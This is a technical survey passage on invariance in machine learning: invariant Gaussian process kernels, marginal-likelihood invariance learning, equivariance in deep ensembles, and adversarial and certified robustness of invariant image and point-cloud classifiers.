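If a Gaussian process has an invariant kernel, its predictions are also invariant. The posterior mean at x is a weighted sum of the covariances k(x, xᵢ) with the training inputs xᵢ, and none of these changes when x moves within its orbit. The posterior variance is constant on the orbit for the same reason. Every member of an orbit therefore gets the same prediction and the same uncertainty, whatever the training data. This does not guarantee that the prediction is stable under every small perturbation, because most of those perturbations move x out of its orbit.

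The theorem also covers constraints that do not come from a group. For example, a function has zero integral over an interval exactly when subtracting its average leaves it unchanged. Ginsbourger and colleagues fitted such a function, a sum of three cosines and a sine, from its values at 12 points. The root integrated squared error was 1.06 with a squared exponential kernel and 0.04 with a kernel that built in the zero integral.

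In another example, they used a process whose functions all solve the differential equation y″ + y = 2x. After observations at two points, the posterior variance was zero everywhere. A strong enough constraint can thus remove a Gaussian process's uncertainty even far from the data, but this is justified only if the constraint is true.

### Building an invariant kernel

Averaging over the orbit, which makes any network invariant, also works for Gaussian processes. Take a process u with any kernel k and a group of n transformations, and define f(x) as the average of u(T₁x), …, u(Tₙx). Averages of jointly normal variables are normal, so f is again a Gaussian process. Its kernel is

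k_G(x, x′) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(Tᵢx, Tⱼx′),

the average of the original kernel over all pairs of transformed inputs. It is invariant for the same reason that an orbit-averaged network is.

For sign flips on the line, the group has two members and the sum has four terms. With the squared exponential kernel, these terms are equal in pairs, which leaves

k_G(x, x′) = [k(x, x′) + k(x, −x′)] / 2.

With a lengthscale of 1, k_G(1, 1) = (1 + 0.135)/2 = 0.568, and k_G(−1, 1) has the same value. Given the observation f(1) = 1, the posterior mean at −1 is 0.568/0.568 = 1 and the variance is 0.568 − 0.568²/0.568 = 0, so the observation fully determines the value at −1. At x = 3, the covariance with the observation is only 0.068, so the posterior mean is 0.12 and the variance falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

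The prior variance now depends on x, and is 1 at x = 0, 0.57 at x = 1 and 0.50 at x = 3. Averaging u(x) and u(−x) leaves the variance unchanged at zero, where they are the same value, and nearly halves it far from zero, where they are nearly independent.

Computing k_G can take many evaluations of k. The group of circular shifts of a 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 members, so a single value of k_G takes 614,656 evaluations. If the distribution of u is already invariant, as it is with the squared exponential kernel, one of the two sums is redundant and 784 evaluations are enough.

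One can also map each input to a representative of its orbit and apply an ordinary kernel to the representatives. This gives k(|x|, |x′|) for sign flips. The prior variance is then 1 everywhere, but functions drawn from the process can have a kink at zero. Ginsbourger and colleagues built a rotation-invariant kernel this way, using only each point's distance from the origin.

Another option is to replace the average over pairs with the maximum. *Symmetry-Aware Bayesian Optimization via Max Kernels* (2025) develops this for Bayesian optimisation, which uses a Gaussian process to choose where to evaluate a resource-intensive function next when searching for its best value. For sign flips and the squared exponential kernel, the maximum is again k(|x|, |x′|). In general, a maximum of kernels need not be a valid kernel, so the method corrects the maximum to make it one.

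Brown, Cioba and Bogunovic (2024) had already shown that invariant kernels greatly reduce the number of evaluations that Bayesian optimisation needs, and derived upper and lower bounds on that number. In the 2025 paper, the maximum did better than the average in practice, although the usual theory predicts that it would do no better. The choice between invariant kernels for the same group therefore affects performance, and theory does not yet determine which one to use.

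### Why the marginal likelihood can choose an invariance

So far the modeller has had to know the right group in advance. The marginal likelihood offers a way to choose it from the training data. For a Gaussian process with noise variance σ² and N labels y, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log det(K + σ²I) − (N/2) log 2π,

where K is the kernel matrix of the training inputs. The first term is low when the prior makes the observed labels unlikely. The second is low when the prior spreads its probability over many possible sets of labels.

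Take two labels, one at x = 1 and one at x = −1, with a noise variance of 0.1. The log marginal likelihoods are:

| Labels at 1 and −1 | Squared exponential kernel | Invariant kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −2.74 | −1.60 |
| 1 and −1 | −2.96 | −10.79 |

Compared with the plain kernel, the invariant kernel makes the labels about 3 times more probable when they agree and about 2,500 times less probable when they disagree.

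We could not have chosen between the two kernels by how well they fit the training data, because with both labels equal to 1, the posterior mean at each training input is 0.92 under either kernel. In general, an invariant model is a restricted version of a more flexible one, so imposing an invariance cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data.

van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood*, explain the difference with the product rule, p(y₁, y₂) = p(y₁) p(y₂ | y₁). The label at x = 1 contributes about −1.4 under the plain kernel and −1.5 under the invariant one. Given that label, the plain kernel predicts 0.12 at x = −1 and the invariant kernel predicts 0.85. The second label is in fact 1, and it contributes −1.3 under the plain kernel but only −0.1 under the invariant one. The marginal likelihood thus rewards a model for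 predicting some of the training labels from the others, which is similar to what a test set measures.

*Last Layer Marginal Likelihood for Invariance Learning* (Schwöbel, Ober and colleagues, 2022) compares a plain Gaussian process with a sign-invariant one on a symmetric function on the line. The plain process had a mean squared error of 0.047 on the training data and 0.572 on the test data, while the invariant process had errors of 0.100 and 0.235. Choosing by training error would therefore select the wrong model. The log marginal likelihood was correctly higher for the invariant process, at −12.2 compared with −13.16, but this is a weak preference, equivalent to a marginal likelihood ratio of about 2.6.

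Data augmentation does not combine well with this approach. Suppose there is one real label of 1 at x = 1, and the modeller adds a copy of it at x = −1. A plain Gaussian process treats the copy as an independent measurement and predicts 0.92 at both points, whereas one with the invariant kernel counts the label once and predicts 0.85. Van der Wilk and colleagues object that such invented observations can make the posterior overconfident and that they make the marginal likelihood useless for comparing models.

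### Learning how much invariance to use

To keep a 6 distinct from a 9, van der Wilk and colleagues only ask for insensitivity, meaning that f(x) and f(Tx) rarely differ by much when T is random. Instead of an orbit, they use a distribution p(xₐ | x) over altered copies xₐ of the input, such as rotations by a random angle between −α and α. The kernel becomes

k_f(x, x′) = ∬ p(xₐ | x) p(xₐ′ | x′) k(xₐ, xₐ′) dxₐ dxₐ′,

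which is the double sum with integrals in place of the sums. For rotations, α = 0 gives back the plain kernel and α = 180° gives strict invariance.

The function's values at two inputs are strongly correlated if the inputs' altered copies overlap. With α = 30°, a 6 and the same 6 turned by 10° share five-sixths of their range of angles. A 6 turned by 180° shares none of that range with the upright 6, so the model can still classify it as a 9.

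The correlation between f(x) and f(xₐ) also limits how much f is likely to change. If the kernel is scaled so that the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the expected squared difference between f(x) and f(xₐ) is 2(1 − k_f(x, xₐ)). A correlation of 0.99 gives an expected squared difference of 0.02, so by Markov's inequality the probability that the squared difference exceeds 0.2 is at most 10%. This is only an average-case guarantee, for functions drawn from the prior.

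We can learn the parameter α by adjusting it to raise the marginal likelihood, but computing that likelihood exactly requires inverting a matrix with a row for every training example, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of examples. For images, the integrals in the kernel also have no closed form.

To avoid the large matrix, they use a standard approximation with M inducing points, where M is much smaller than the number of training examples. These are adjustable pseudo-observations that summarise what the data reveal about the function. Let u now stand for the values at the inducing points, p(u) for their prior and q for the approximate posterior. Then

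log p(y) ≥ Σₙ E_q[log p(yₙ | f(xₙ))] − KL[q(u) ‖ p(u)].

The sum measures how well the approximate posterior fits the labels, and the KL divergence measures how far it has moved from the prior. The gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as the approximate posterior approaches the true one. Since the right-hand side is a lower bound, one can safely raise it by gradient ascent, though the gap may vary with α and bias the choice of α.

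The inducing points describe the function before averaging, so the covariances among them use only the plain kernel k. The integrals appear only in the posterior mean and variance at each training image, and they can be estimated from randomly altered copies of that image. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a result on average, so the estimator for squared quantities leaves out each copy's product with itself. The resulting estimate of the bound is unbiased. It can also be differentiated with respect to α, because each random angle is α times a random number between −1 and 1.

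In the first experiment, the task was to separate odd from even digits after rotating each image by a random angle of up to 90 or up to 180 degrees. The method recovered the range of angles approximately, though it underestimated the 180-degree range. On ordinary MNIST digits the test errors were:

| Kernel | Test error |
|---|---|
| Squared exponential | 2.15% |
| Learned rotations | 2.08% |
| Learned local deformations | 1.47% |
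| Learned rotations, shifts, scalings and shears | 1.35% |

Rotation alone helped very little, which makes sense because the digits are mostly upright. Other methods had much lower errors on MNIST by then, so the result is evidence that the learned invariance helps, not that Gaussian processes are competitive image classifiers.

Results were worse on MNIST digits rotated by arbitrary angles. The models with learned invariance beat the plain kernel but did worse than a model with full rotation invariance fixed in advance. The bound was highest for the fixed model, which the optimiser had failed to find, so the objective was right but hard to maximise.

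### Applying the method to neural networks

The marginal likelihood of a neural network is an integral over all its weights, which cannot be calculated exactly for a deep network. Schwöbel and colleagues tried the simplest workaround, replacing only the last layer with a Gaussian process. If h(x) is the features that the rest of the network computes, the kernel is k(h(x), h(x′)), averaged over altered copies of both images as before.

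Training everything together failed. The marginal likelihood only penalises complexity in the last layer, so the earlier layers were free to overfit. They mapped all training images of a class to almost the same features, whatever their orientation, and at that point more rotation invariance could no longer improve the predictions on the training set. Training the network first, and then alternating between the network and the Gaussian process, solved the problem on simple images. On rotated MNIST, the accuracies were:

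| Model | No invariance | Learned invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process on pixels | 83.6% | 95.2% |
| Gaussian process as last layer | 93.9% | 99.0% |

An ordinary network reached 94.3%. On upright digits, 1,250 training images with learned invariance almost matched an ordinary network trained on the whole dataset.

The method could not learn any invariance on CIFAR-10, and a follow-up experiment showed why. When the network had been trained with almost no augmentation, adding more than a little invariance in the last layer quickly reduced accuracy. Accuracy did not fall this way when the network and the last layer had been prepared for the same level of invariance. The features and the invariance therefore have to change together, and updating them alternately prevents that.

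Immer, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations*, approximate the marginal likelihood of the whole network instead. The Laplace approximation replaces the function inside the integral with a bell-shaped peak at the trained weights θ*:

log p(D) ≈ log p(D, θ*) − ½ log det(H / 2π),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −log p(D, θ) at the peak. The area under a peak is roughly its height times its width, and H determines the width. If the curvature in one direction is 100 times larger, the peak is 10 times narrower in that direction, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by 2.3. The approximation thus favours solutions that don't depend on finely tuned weights.

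For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block of H has 10¹² entries. The Kronecker product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, which have 2 million entries in total, approximates this block. The network averages its outputs over randomly altered copies of each image, in training and in use. Both terms of the approximation then depend on the range of alterations, and gradient ascent can adjust that range while the network trains.

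The experiments tested a ResNet on original CIFAR-10 images and on randomly rotated, shifted or scaled versions. The comparison included Augerino, an earlier method that directly rewards larger ranges of transformation.

| CIFAR-10 images | No learned invariance | Augerino | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by any angle | 54.2% | 75.4% | 79.5% |
| Rotated by limited angles | 59.9% | 74.8% | 77.7% |
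| Shifted | 69.7% | 73.7% | 79.2% |
| Scaled | 66.1% | 72.1% | 76.0% |
| Original | 74.1% | 79.0% | 84.2% |

With a larger network, accuracy on the original images rose from 85.2% to 92.0%. The tables do not compare the method with hand-picked augmentation, which most engineers would use, so they show that it finds useful invariances but not that it finds better ones than people do. The method also needs several passes through the network for every prediction. On some of the scaled images it learned invariance to shifts instead of scalings, possibly because it chose the horizontal and vertical scalings independently while the images were scaled equally in both directions. Immer and colleagues concede that the accuracy of their approximation is hard to verify. Unlike the variational bound, the approximation can be too high as well as too low.

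Two papers continue this line of work. *Stochastic Marginal Likelihood Gradients using Neural Tangent Kernels* (2023) is about estimating the gradients, and *Learning Layer-wise Equivariances Automatically using Gradients* (2023) applies the idea to the equivariance of individual layers. Finding symmetries in data is still an open problem, and *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) contributes new theory.

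### What survives in infinitely wide convolutional networks

Infinitely wide Bayesian networks are Gaussian processes, and whether a convolutional network's kernel is invariant in this limit depends on pooling. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, compared convolutional networks with otherwise identical networks that have separate filter weights at each position. Without pooling layers, the two kinds of network have the same Gaussian process in the limit. So although sharing weights across positions makes a convolutional layer equivariant to shifts, it has no effect on the predictions of infinitely wide networks without pooling.

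A very small network shows the reason. Let each filter cover one pixel and multiply it by a random weight with variance 1, with no bias and no non-linearity. Without pooling, the last layer has a separate random weight for every position. Products of responses at different positions then average to zero, so, up to a constant, the kernel for images with d pixels is

k(x, x′) = (1/d) Σₐ xₐ x′ₐ.

This formula is the same with or without shared filter weights, because it compares each position in one image only with the same position in the other. It gives a covariance of 0 for (1, 0, 0, 0) and its shifted copy (0, 1, 0, 0), so learning the label of one image doesn't change the model's prediction for the other.

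With shared filter weights and global average pooling, the products of responses at different positions no longer vanish:

k(x, x′) = (1/d²) Σₐ Σ_b xₐ x′_b.

The covariance between the two images is now 1/16, which is also the variance of each, so they are perfectly correlated and the model must give them the same output. This is the double-sum construction with positions in place of transformed images. If the filters did not share weights, the terms with a ≠ b would vanish even with pooling and the covariance would again be 0, so invariance in the limit requires both weight sharing and pooling.

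Finite convolutional networks trained by gradient descent benefit from weight sharing even without pooling, so the infinite Bayesian limit does not describe them well in this respect. In the infinite limit for gradient descent, pooling also makes the tangent kernel shift-invariant, and Singla and colleagues use this kernel to derive the margins of their classifiers.

### Ensembles trained on augmented data

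A deep ensemble averages the outputs of networks trained from different random starting weights. *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that ensembles of infinitely wide networks are exactly equivariant if the training data includes every example transformed by every member of a finite group (full data augmentation). The individual networks do not need an equivariant architecture. The result holds at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike any in the training set.

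For a fully connected network and labels that the transformations leave alone, the proof starts from the average output after training for a time t at learning rate η:

f̄(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ [I − exp(−ηt Θ(X, X))] y.

The tangent kernel Θ satisfies Θ(Tx, Tx′) = Θ(x, x′). This condition makes a Gaussian process's distribution over functions invariant, but it does not guarantee that each function is invariant. It also means that moving the test input from x to Tx has the same effect as keeping x and applying T⁻¹ to every training input. A fully augmented training set contains every transformed version of each example, all with the same label, so applying T⁻¹ only reorders examples that share a label. The prediction therefore does not change, and f̄(Tx) = f̄(x).

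In the sign-flip example, the ensemble's mean is symmetric, but its individual members are not. With the plain squared exponential kernel, observing f(1) = 1 and its mirrored copy, f(−1) = 1, gives the posterior mean 0.88[k(x, 1) + k(x, −1)]. This mean is symmetric and equal to the one that the invariant kernel gives after a single observation. But in functions drawn from this posterior, the values at 3 and −3 have a correlation of only 0.002. Their difference has a standard deviation of 1.40 in a single draw and 0.14 in an average of 100 draws. With the invariant kernel, the difference is zero in every draw.

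Practical ensembles contain finitely many networks of finite width, so they are only approximately invariant. Augmentation also cannot include every transformation in a continuous group, such as the group of rotations. Gerken and Kessel bound the resulting errors and report that even small ensembles were nearly equivariant on a model of magnetic spins, photographs of clothing and microscope images of tissue. These guarantees do not cover a single trained network used on its own.

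*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the result from infinitely wide networks to finite ones, to stochastic gradient descent with random augmentation, and to any compact group, including the continuous group of rotations. The result follows from a symmetry in the weights. For a fully connected network, mirroring the image has the same effect on the output as swapping the first-layer weights of mirrored pixels. A set of random starting weights is equally likely before and after the swap. Training with mirror augmentation preserves this symmetry, so the average output over all starting weights is the same for an image and its mirror image.

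*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) applies the same idea to a Bayesian neural network, which avoids the compute needed to train many networks by learning a distribution over weights in one training run. The paper assumes that the transformations act on the weights in a compatible way, that the prior is symmetric under this action, and that the data are fully augmented. If the learned distribution starts out symmetric, gradient descent keeps it symmetric, and the average prediction is exactly equivariant throughout training. In practice one averages over a finite sample of T networks, and the bound on the resulting error shrinks like 1/√T, so reducing the bound tenfold takes 100 times as many samples.

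The theorem does not imply that a distribution that starts out asymmetric will become symmetric. If the training loss has a single best solution, it must be symmetric, but if there are several, the transformations may turn one into another. Dong and colleagues therefore tested three ways of making the distribution more symmetric during training. On image classification, one of them, which they call orbit expansion, improved both equivariance and overall performance compared with ordinary augmented training.

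## Which attacks invariance protects against

Suppose an attacker can only replace an image x with T(x), where T is any transformation in a given group. If the model f is exactly invariant to that group, then f(T(x)) = f(x) for every such T, so no attack changes a prediction. Accuracy under the worst attack therefore equals ordinary accuracy, even if the attacker knows the weights and can try every transformation in the group.

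Invariance to a group of transformations protects only against attacks that use transformations in that group. Suppose a classifier labels a signal by whether its average pixel is above or below 2.45. The signal (1, 2, 3, 4) and all its circular shifts have an average of 2.5, so they get the same label. But a real camera that moves one place to the right loses the 1 and gains whatever lies beyond the 4. If that is a 0, the new signal is (2, 3, 4, 0), with an average of 2.25, and the label changes. Subtracting 0.1 from every pixel of the original signal, which no shift can do, lowers the average to 2.4 and also changes the label.

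Interpolation doesn't change this average, but it changes other invariant quantities. Shifting the signal circularly by half a pixel, with each new pixel the mean of two neighbours, gives (1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 2.5). The largest pixel value is invariant to whole-pixel shifts, but here it falls from 4 to 3.5. An attack is on-group if it uses only transformations in the model's group; otherwise it is off-group. Most realistic attacks on image classifiers are off-group, because moving an image ordinarily involves cropping or interpolation.

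### Worst-case rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured how much small rotations and shifts reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks. Their attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and then shift it by up to about 10% of its size in each direction (3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 24 on ImageNet), with black pixels filling the empty space.

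Such an attack has only three parameters, the angle and two shifts, so it is feasible to search a grid of them. With 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, the grid holds 775 versions of each image, and the attack succeeds if the network misclassifies any of them. They compared this search with two cheaper ones. One tries 10 random transformations and keeps the worst. The other takes 200 gradient steps on the three parameters. The accuracies of ordinary networks were:

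| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gradient search for rotations and shifts that fool the network did about as well as a single random guess. With pixel perturbations, by contrast, gradient attacks from many starting points reach nearly the same high loss. To find out why gradient search failed, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against the angle and the shift. The plots had many low peaks, and gradient ascent stops at the nearest one. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is almost no guide. The angles that fooled the ImageNet networks also did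 not form a single interval. Testing the CIFAR-10 network with gradients alone would have given a robust accuracy of 63%, when the true figure was below 3%.

Rotating an image pushes its corners out of the frame, but the failures persisted even without this loss of information. New networks trained on images placed on a larger black canvas, which kept the whole image in the frame, had a grid accuracy of only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

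Training against l∞ perturbations did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts. Under the grid attack, networks trained this way had an accuracy of 6.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the ordinary network, and 1.2% on MNIST, far below it. When an attacker combined l∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. A defence against one kind of attack therefore seems to give little protection against the other.

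Training on randomly rotated and shifted images raised grid accuracy to 95.8% on MNIST and 58.9% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached only 32.9%, and ordinary accuracy fell by 10 points. Training on the worst of 10 random transformations raised grid accuracy to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet, with no loss of ordinary accuracy on ImageNet. Another method combines the network's predictions on several random transformations of each test image by vote, a rough form of averaging over the orbit. Used together with worst-of-10 training, it gave a grid accuracy of 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

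### Equivariant networks under the same attacks

Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested several networks with rotation equivariance built in, using rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. They reported the average share of these transformations that made a correct prediction wrong, so their figures don't measure robustness to the worst transformation in that range.

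On CIFAR-10, combined rotations and shifts fooled an ordinary residual network 88.4% of the time and a version equivariant to quarter-turns and reflections 70.1% of the time. For rotations alone, the rates were 77.9% and 52.1%. These absolute rates are surprisingly high, given that Engstrom and colleagues' network still had 60.9% accuracy under a random transformation from a wider range of angles. The comparison between the two networks is therefore more informative than either rate. On ImageNet, a different rotation-equivariant design reduced the attack success rate only from 6.8% to 5.7%.

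The group argument does not explain the improvement on CIFAR-10. The attacker rotated images by −10 to 10 degrees, and the only one of these rotations in the network's group is the rotation by zero. The improvement must have come from the features the network learned. A result on MNIST also shows that having the right symmetry is not enough. A network designed for rotations by any angle was fooled 20.5% of the time, compared with 6.2% for an ordinary network and 3.4% for the quarter-turn network. Most of the any-angle network's failures came from shifts.

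Equivariant networks lost most of their advantage against attacks that were less like the transformations in the group. One attack bends the image by moving each pixel a small distance, and on CIFAR-10 it succeeded 83.4% of the time against the ordinary network and 83.1% against the equivariant one. The fast gradient sign method and another standard pixel attack succeeded nearly every time against almost all of the networks.

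Yang and colleagues then used the 775-point grid attack to compare equivariant networks with ordinary networks trained with a penalty for changing their output when an image is transformed. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The penalty in this table is the KL divergence between the predictions for an image and for its transformed copy.

| Network and training | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, grid |
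|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 9.5% | 95.5% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary, random rotations | 89.9% | 58.3% | 94.0% | 82.6% |
| Ordinary, penalty on random copies | 89.3% | 73.5% | 96.2% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary, penalty on worst of 10 copies | 90.4% | 77.5% | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Quarter-turn equivariant | 93.4% | 16.9% | 96.1% | 25.1% |
| Quarter-turn equivariant, random rotations | 93.1% | 71.6% | 95.1% | 84.9% |

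The built-in symmetry alone raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 7 points, while training the same network on rotated images raised it by another 55. Two designs that estimate an image's transformation and correct for it also relied on rotated training images on SVHN, scoring 13.2% and 36.7% without them and 84.2% and 79.3% with them. A finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly in the cases checked, so accuracy on the coarse grid is probably close to the true worst case.

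The penalised networks lost about 2 points of ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but gained on SVHN. Yang and colleagues had proved that invariance does not reduce accuracy when the labels are also invariant, but the proof assumes unlimited data. They also proved a converse, that if the data include every allowed version of each image, the classifier with the lowest ordinary loss must be invariant. This fits the gain on SVHN, whose house numbers are photographed at many angles.

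Engstrom and colleagues had judged gradient search too unreliable for finding worst-case transformations, even during training. Yang and colleagues agreed that it makes a poor attack, but found that five gradient steps were enough to choose useful training examples. Their best CIFAR-10 result, 78.9%, came from a network trained this way.

On-group attacks could not be tested until networks were close to exactly invariant. In 2026, Michaeli and colleagues attacked the alias-free transformer, which is almost invariant to circular shifts, including shifts by a fraction of a pixel. They compared it with a version that keeps its positional encoding, which makes it only roughly invariant, and with one that drops the encoding after training.

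When the attacker chose the worst circular shift, the version that kept the encoding lost far more accuracy than the other two. When the attacker instead cropped a moving window, or shifted by a fraction of a pixel with ordinary bilinear interpolation, the three versions performed much more alike, so strict invariance lost most of its advantage. This agrees with Shifman and Weiss's earlier finding that realistic one-pixel shifts still fool networks built for circular shifts.

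Dropping the encoding after training reduced accuracy only slightly. That network scored 71.1% on ImageNet both with and without random circular shifts, while the network that kept the encoding fell from 71.4% to 70.3% when images were shifted. An engineer who expects only natural photographs might reasonably prefer to keep the encoding, but an attacker could exploit the network's sensitivity to shifts.

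### How a known invariance enlarges a proven guarantee

A certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same for every input in a stated set, usually a ball of radius r around x. If the model is also invariant to a group, the certificate covers more than the ball. Let x′ be any input, however far away, and suppose some T in the group moves it into the ball. Then

f(x′) = f(T(x′)) = f(x).

The first equality holds because f is invariant, and the second because T(x′) is in the ball. The prediction is therefore constant on every transformed copy of the ball. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) calls this an orbit-based certificate and applies it to point clouds, which are lists of points in space.

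For example, suppose a certificate for a cloud of three points in the plane, (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), covers every change of size less than 0.5. The size of a change is its l2 norm over all six coordinates, with points compared in the order they are listed. To use an invariance, we first align the altered cloud with the original as closely as the group allows, then measure the remaining change.

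| Change to the cloud | Size | Invariance used | Size after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the first two points in the opposite order and raise the third by 0.3 | 4.25 | Order of points | 0.30 |
| Move every point right by 1 and raise the third by 0.3 | 1.76 | Translation | 0.24 |
| Rotate by 10 degrees about the origin | 0.87 | Rotation | 0 |
| Raise the third point by 0.6 | 0.60 | Translation | 0.49 |

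The original certificate covers none of these changes, but the enlarged certificate covers all four if the classifier has the invariance listed in the third column. In the last row, moving one point raises the centre of the cloud by 0.2, and a translation can undo that part of the change. The three points are then off by −0.2, −0.2 and 0.4, a change of size 0.49. For translations, the best alignment subtracts the average displacement from every point. For rotations, the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives the best angle.

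Translation invariance makes the certified region infinitely large, since the cloud can move any distance. The benefit is smaller for images under circular shifts. An MNIST image has 784 shifts, so the one ball becomes at most 784 balls of the same radius. An attacker who adds faint noise to the original image stays inside or just outside the first ball, and the others are usually too far away to protect against this attack. This also assumes that r stays fixed, but building in an invariance can shrink r, as it did for the white dot and the black dot.

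### Randomized smoothing

To use this argument, one first needs a certified ball. Schuchardt and Günnemann get it from randomized smoothing, which works with any classifier. We add random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, many times over, and record the label that the classifier gives each noisy copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label has probability p > 0.5, no perturbation with an l2 size below

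r = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.8, r is 0.42. In practice one estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability, such as 99.9%, rather than with certainty.

Schuchardt and Günnemann proved that adding noise preserves invariance to rotations, reflections, translations and reorderings of the points. The noise has the same distribution in every direction and for every point, so rotating a point cloud and then adding noise gives the same distribution as adding noise and then rotating.

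The orbit-based certificate is not always the best possible one. The formula for r assumes the worst classifier that gives the label with probability p, and that classifier has a flat decision boundary. If we know that the real classifier is invariant, we only need to consider the worst invariant one. Schuchardt and Günnemann derived the tight certificate for this case. For translations, it is identical to the orbit-based certificate, so knowing that the classifier is invariant can't strengthen the guarantee any further. For rotations, the tight certificate is strictly stronger, except when the altered cloud is a rotated copy of the original.

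When a point cloud consists of a single point in the plane, a rotation-invariant classifier can use only that point's distance from the origin, so its decision boundaries are circles. If the point is close to the origin compared with the noise, these circles differ substantially from the straight boundary of the worst case, and the true guarantee is larger than the formula gives. This advantage disappears when the point is far away, because the relevant part of the circle is then nearly straight.

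In the paper's example, an attack only rescales the cloud, so rotating it back does not help. With σ = 0.5, p = 0.8 and a cloud of size 0.01, the orbit-based certificate covers changes up to about 0.4 and the tight one up to 0.73. But a cloud 50 times smaller than the noise is not realistic. The average size was 10.67 for MNIST digits converted to point clouds and 19.17 for the 3D shapes in ModelNet40, and noise anywhere near that strong would have ruined the classifier's accuracy.

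They then perturbed real clouds by 0.1, rotated them by up to 10 degrees, and tried to certify the predictions with σ = 0.1. The ordinary certificate failed for almost every cloud at 2 degrees. This is unsurprising for the digits, because a 2-degree rotation moves a cloud of size 10.67 by 0.37, and even p = 0.999 gives a radius of only 0.31. The angle had almost no effect on either invariance-aware certificate. The conservative estimate of the tight certificate certified no sample that the orbit-based certificate could not, so the simpler orbit-based argument is good enough for realistic data.

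### Tasks whose correct output changes with the input

In some tasks, unlike those discussed so far, the correct output changes when the group acts on the input. For example, if a program predicts the forces on the atoms of a molecule, rotating the molecule should rotate the forces. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, argue that the usual definition of robustness measures both the input change and the output change wrongly for such tasks.

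The problem with inputs is that two descriptions of the same object can be far apart. Take a network of four people in which 1 knows 2, 2 knows 3, and 3 knows 4. Swapping the names of persons 2 and 3 gives the links 1–3, 3–2 and 2–4. Compared link by link, two links have disappeared and two have appeared, so the distance is 4, yet the structure is the same. Schuchardt and colleagues ask for a distance with three properties. It must be the same for every transformed version of x′, it must never exceed the original distance, and it must be as large as those two conditions allow. They prove that exactly one distance satisfies all three:

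d̂(x, x′) = min over T of d(x, T(x′)).

This is the distance after the best alignment, as in the point-cloud table. For graphs, it is the graph edit distance, the fewest links one must add or remove to make two graphs identical up to renaming their nodes.

For outputs, suppose a program watches drone footage and predicts that a car will move in the direction (0, 1). If the drone turns so that the image rotates a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the correct prediction becomes (−1, 0). Under the usual definition, this correct change is an error of size √2, and a program that keeps predicting (0, 1) is perfectly robust. Undoing the rotation before comparing the predictions fixes this. The correct prediction becomes (0, 1) again, with no error, while the unchanged one becomes (1, 0), with an error of √2. Taking the best alignment of the outputs, as for the inputs, would not work, because a program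 that rotated its predictions arbitrarily would then count as robust.

A prediction f(x) is robust in their sense if

d_out(f(x), T⁻¹(f(T(x′)))) ≤ δ

for every x′ within distance ε of x and every T in the group. If the group contains only the transformation that does nothing, this is ordinary robustness. If ε = 0, it limits how far the model departs from exact equivariance. The group in the definition is the symmetry of the task, whether or not the model shares it, so someone has to know that symmetry in advance. A distance that ignores rotation is suitable for outlining cell nuclei but not for telling a 6 from a 9.

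If the model is exactly equivariant, T⁻¹(f(T(x′))) equals f(x′), so T drops out of the condition in the new definition. The model is then robust in the new sense if and only if it is robust in the ordinary sense. Existing certificates that a graph network tolerates a few changed links therefore also hold for graph edit distance with no further computation, even though deciding whether that distance is below a given number is NP-hard. Attacks carry over too, since any ordinary adversarial example also violates the new definition.

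This shortcut requires exact equivariance, which image models can lose through interpolation. Smoothing can also destroy it. For example, a smoothed model with vector outputs might combine the noisy predictions by taking the median of each coordinate. The median of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) is (0, 0). Rotating all three by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0), whose median is (0, 0.71), so the combined prediction has not rotated with the others. Schuchardt and colleagues show that smoothing preserves equivariance if both the noise and the rule for combining predictions respect the group. For rotations, one suitable rule returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the predictions.

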